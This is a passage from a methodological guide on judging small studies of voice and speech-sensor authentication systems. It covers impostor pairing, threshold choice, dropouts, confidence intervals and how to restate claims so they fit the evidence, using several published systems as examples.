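The claim that VAuth works regardless of language rests on four extra speakers, one each of Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Persian. The system performed badly for the Korean speaker when the sensor was on a pair of glasses. Feng and colleagues attribute this to Korean lacking nasal consonants. Korean does have them, though speakers often weaken them at the start of a word. With only one speaker per language, readers cannot separate the effect of the language from that of the speaker or the fit of the glasses.

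### Step 5: check how the testers paired impostors

Readers need to know who played the impostors, whether they were the same sex as their targets, and whether the training data included the impostors' voices. A paper fails this check if it reports a FAR without this information, or if its "false positives" do not involve impostors at all.

VAuth's false positive rate of 0.09% measures how often the system confuses two commands from the same person. Feng and colleagues compared the vibrations from each of a participant's 30 commands with the microphone recordings of that participant's other commands. This is a demanding test in one way, because the voice is the same in both signals. But it includes no second speaker, so the rate is not a false acceptance rate in the usual sense.

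Ineza and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each user, with that user's first session as the genuine examples and other participants' recordings as the impostors. They tested it on the second session, again with the other participants as impostors. The impostors in the test were therefore probably people the classifier had been trained on. A real thief's voice would not be in the training data, and might be harder to detect. The team acknowledges that the test does not cover users who are absent from the system's development.

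*AuthGlass* avoids this problem by testing only on people left out of training. However, a test set of six would contain, on average, four men and two women. Each woman would then be compared with only one other woman, and a man and a woman are usually easier to tell apart than two people of the same sex.

### Step 6: check whether the threshold came from the same people

Mansfield and Wayman require testers comparing algorithms to use data that the developers have not seen. A paper breaks this rule if it uses the test results to choose a threshold or any other setting. Calculating an EER always involves such a choice, and *Beyond the Voice* chooses a separate threshold for each participant to suit that person's own test session.

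Comparing a system's published accuracy with its equal error rate (EER) can show that the threshold changed. At the equal-error threshold, the FAR and FRR are the same, so accuracy must be 100% minus the EER, whatever the mix of trials. VoiceGesture's published accuracy is 99.3%, but its EER against replayed speech was 1.26%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 98.74%. The two figures must come from different thresholds or different calculations, so a reader cannot combine them into one description of the system.

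*AuthGlass* also has a weakness in its separate check for live speech. Xu and colleagues set two similarity thresholds so that each would accept 97% of the genuine recordings. If they used the same recordings to measure acceptance, a figure near 97% would only reflect the choice of threshold. They also searched for the best seven-microphone layout. With one microphone fixed and 13 others to choose from, there are 1,716 possibilities. The best layout detected the hardest type of attack with over 96% accuracy, compared with 76% with all the microphones. Some of that gain may be luck, because the best of so many layouts will partly fit the peculiarities of these 42 people. Testing the chosen layout on new people would show how much of the gain remains.

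### Step 7: look for dropouts and failed enrolments

The system may work worst for people who could not enrol or who left the study early. Two warning signs are an unexplained change in the number of participants and a mention of removing "unusable" recordings without a count.

A reader can check for missing attempts by multiplying the numbers of people, phrases and repetitions and comparing the result with the reported number of trials. In VoiceGesture's test, 21 people made 10 attempts at each of 10 passphrases, which gives exactly the 2,100 genuine trials in the paper. In *AuthGlass*, 42 people × 15 phrases × 6 repetitions gives exactly 3,780. A full set of recordings can mean that every attempt worked the first time, or that the team repeated failed attempts until they worked. Xu and colleagues checked each recording by hand "to confirm successful recording" and do not give the number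 of repeats. Customers would count failed attempts, so leaving them out could make a system look more accurate than it would be in use.

Ineza and colleagues asked participants to return at least a day later for a second session. They mention no dropouts, although some would be normal in such a study. A statement that everyone returned would have removed the doubt.

Feng and colleagues handle difficult users better. Two of their 18 participants had trouble when they wore the sensor as a necklace. The team kept both in the results, investigated, and found that these two had spoken more quietly than the others.

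### Step 8: find or compute the interval

If a paper reports an error rate to two decimal places and no interval, readers can compute a rough one. The number of people with serious trouble is often the easiest starting point, and exact 95% intervals for two of the four studies are wide:

- In the seated test of *Beyond the Voice*, 3 of 32 people had an EER above 30%. The true share of such users could be anywhere from 2% to 25%.
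- With VAuth's necklace, 2 of 18 people had trouble, which gives a range of 1% to 35%.

The median in the first result also hides the users with the highest error rates. Ineza and colleagues acknowledge this, but chose the median because extreme values do not distort it. Even if the other 29 people had an EER of zero, the average would be at least 2.8%, nearly three times the reported median.

All three of these people were non-native English speakers, but that is weak evidence that the system performs differently for native and non-native speakers. The study had 20 non-native speakers. If all 20 were in the seated test, three people drawn at random from its participants would all be non-native 23% of the time. The result is still a good reason for a larger test.

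When a paper gives only an overall rate, readers can use an effective sample size to estimate the uncertainty. If one person's attempts have a correlation of 0.3, as assumed earlier, VoiceGesture's 2,100 genuine trials are equivalent to about 68 independent ones. If its FRR was 1.26%, the interval runs from about 0.2% to 7.5%. The same method gives an interval of about 93% to 99% for *AuthGlass*'s 97% accuracy. Neither interval accounts for the difference between students and other users.

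If a paper gives an interval, readers should check that it reflects differences between people, not just between random splits of the same participants.

### Step 9: rewrite the claim to fit the evidence

The last step is to write a claim that the test supports. Papers often acknowledge limitations in one section but ignore them in the abstract. The abstract of *Beyond the Voice* describes the system as robust to differences in spoken language, but near the end the paper calls its comparison of native and non-native speakers preliminary because the group was small and unbalanced.

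| Study | A claim that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Ineza and colleagues | Among 32 seated students, jaw and cheek movements distinguished most people from the other participants on a later day. The system worked badly for three. |
| Xu and colleagues | In a quiet room, the system picked the right speaker from about six people 97% of the time. Most were students with a Chinese accent. |
| Zhang and Yang | Among 21 students aged 21 to 35, the system separated live speech from replayed speech and from four imitators, with errors of about 1% at thresholds chosen afterwards. |
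| Feng and colleagues | For 18 people, the system matched body vibrations to the spoken command about 97% of the time. The test cannot show whether accent or language matters. |

These versions are less impressive than the headlines, but each describes a useful result. A small study is acceptable if it explains any departure from best practice and its likely effect. Mansfield and Wayman accept that testers cannot always follow best practice, and hope that their guidelines will make such explanations easier.

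### What small studies do well

A few people are enough to test whether a new idea can work at all. Before *Beyond the Voice*, it was uncertain whether a sensor under the chin could recognise a speaker. The paper reported a median EER below 1% with that sensor alone in the seated test, with training and testing on different days. Chance could not plausibly produce that in 32 people, so the result justifies a larger study, but it cannot predict the error rate for the public.

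Small groups are also good for comparing two methods if the same people try both. Some voices are harder to recognise than others, but a difficult voice is difficult for both methods, so it has little effect on the difference between them. If method A works better than method B for 15 of 20 people, the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04), although 20 people are far too few to measure either method's error rate precisely.

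Xu and colleagues ran their system and four earlier methods on the same 42 people. One earlier method, which used a single type of neural network on ordinary microphone signals, reached about 80% accuracy, against 97% for the new system. They also removed parts of their own system to see which mattered. With one ordinary microphone, its accuracy was 91%. Such comparisons are fair only if every method gets equal care. The team adapted the earlier methods itself, so the inventors of those methods might have got better results.

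The most valuable use of a small test may be to find serious faults. Suppose a developer claims that a system fails for only 1% of users. If that were true, the chance of three or more failures among 20 randomly chosen people would be:

1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ − 190 × 0.01² × 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 0.001

If a voice authentication system fails for 1% of users, the chance that it fails for three or more people in a 20-person test is about 0.1%. Three failures would therefore be strong evidence against a claimed 1% failure rate. Zero failures would be weak evidence for the claim, because a system that fails for 5% of users has a 36% chance of producing no failures in a test of that size.

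Three people in *Beyond the Voice* had very high error rates. If only 1% of users had error rates that high, a group of 32 would include three or more of them 0.4% of the time.

*Recognizing Hidden-in-the-Ear Private Key for Reliable Silent Speech Interface Using Multi-Task Learning* (2025) shows even more clearly how an average can hide individual failures. Nine men and two women, with a mean age of 22, spelled out words very quietly while earbuds sensed their speech. On average, the system accepted 82% of genuine attempts and 3.2% of impostor attempts. But it almost never accepted two of the 11 people, so the other nine must have had acceptance rates close to 100%, and nobody's rate was near the average. The researchers suspect that the two wore the earbuds differently from one session to the next. Ordinary customers would do that too, so the developers have a fault to fix before they pay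 for a larger test.

A test with only a few people can also expose a weakness to attack. Xu and colleagues imitated the microphone layouts of two commercial products, Rokid's glasses and Ray-Ban Meta's, and applied their own check for live speech. The check was about 50% accurate, no better than chance, against recordings played through the mouth of a dummy wearing the glasses. A small test is enough to show that this check would be useless against such an attack with those layouts, though the result does not describe the products' own security.

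Small tests often miss rare faults. If a problem affects 1% of users, a test group of 20 people has an 82% chance of including nobody affected.

The time that testing takes is a legitimate reason to start with a small group, since the device might not work. In *Beyond the Voice*, each seated participant talked with a researcher in two 15-minute sessions. For 32 people that is 16 hours of conversation, not counting the time to fit and clean the helmet. At the same pace, testing the 1,110 people needed to support an FRR of 0.1% would take 555 hours.

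Privacy is another reason to keep a test group small. Criminals can use voice recordings to clone a voice, so recording fewer people puts fewer at risk. But privacy seldom justifies leaving out the make-up of the group. Feng and colleagues collected no information that could identify their participants, and a count of men and women would not have identified anyone either. More detailed tables do need care. *AuthGlass* had only one native speaker of American English, and classmates might recognise that person if the paper also gave their age and field of study.

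### From "it can work" to "it works equally well for all groups"

Authors often move from a modest claim to an ambitious one without new evidence. The table ranks claims roughly by how much evidence they need. Its numbers come from the earlier calculations, which assume 10 attempts per person and a correlation of 0.3.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Does the 20-person example support it? |
|---|---|---|
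| It can work | A few people, new recordings, and results far better than chance | Yes |
| It has a serious fault | More people with trouble than the claimed failure rate could plausibly produce | No, but one user's refusals need investigating |
| Method A works better than method B for people like these | Both methods on the same people, with equal tuning | Not tested |
| The FRR is below 5% for people like these | At least 23 people and no errors, or more people if there are errors | No |
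| The FAR is below 1% for people like these | Between 25 and 600 people and no false acceptances, depending on how closely the pairs are related | No |
| These rates apply to the customers | The same evidence, from people and conditions that match the intended use | No |
| Every group has an FRR below 6% | About 56 people per group if the true rate is 2% | No |
| It works equally well for all groups | About 311 people per group to show that FRRs of 2% are within 2 points of each other, plus a separate comparison of FARs | No |

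The one user the system refused in the 20-person example does not disprove a 1% failure rate, because at that rate 18% of 20-person groups would include at least one such user. The developers should still find out why the system refused her.

"All groups" also needs a definition, since a study with 311 women and 311 men could support an accuracy claim for each sex but not for each accent.

### A model report

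A complete report of a small test fits in one table, like this one for the hypothetical 20-person example. A complete report would also include the information marked "not stated" here.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target population | Not stated |
| Participants | 16 men and 4 women, aged 20 to 32 |
| Accents and first languages | Not stated |
| Recruitment, exclusions and dropouts | Not stated |
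| Failed enrolments | 0 of 20 |
| Time between enrolment and later attempts | Not stated |
| Recording device and surroundings | Not stated |
| Threshold, and how the testers chose it | Not stated |
| Genuine trials | 200, with 10 per person |
| False rejections | 4, all of one woman |
| FRR | 2% (95% interval 0.4% to 10%) |
| Women with any refusals | 1 of 4 (95% interval 0.6% to 81%) |
| Men with any refusals | 0 of 16 (95% interval 0% to 21%) |
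| Impostor trials | 3,800, all with speakers' ordinary voices |
| Impostor pairs | 190: 120 of two men, 6 of two women, 64 mixed |
| FAR | 0% (95% upper bound 1.6% if all pairs are independent, 26% in the worst case) |
| Attacks not tested | Mimicry, replayed recordings and cloned voices |

The original claim was "98% acceptance of genuine users and 0% false acceptance". A version that fits the evidence would be:

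> We tested the system on 16 men and 4 women aged 20 to 32. It accepted 98% of their genuine attempts (95% interval 90% to 99.6%), and the four it refused were all from one woman. It accepted none of 3,800 impostor attempts in ordinary voices, but with only 20 people we cannot rule out a false accept rate of 1.6%, or possibly higher. The test was too small to compare women with men and did not include imitated, replayed or cloned voices.
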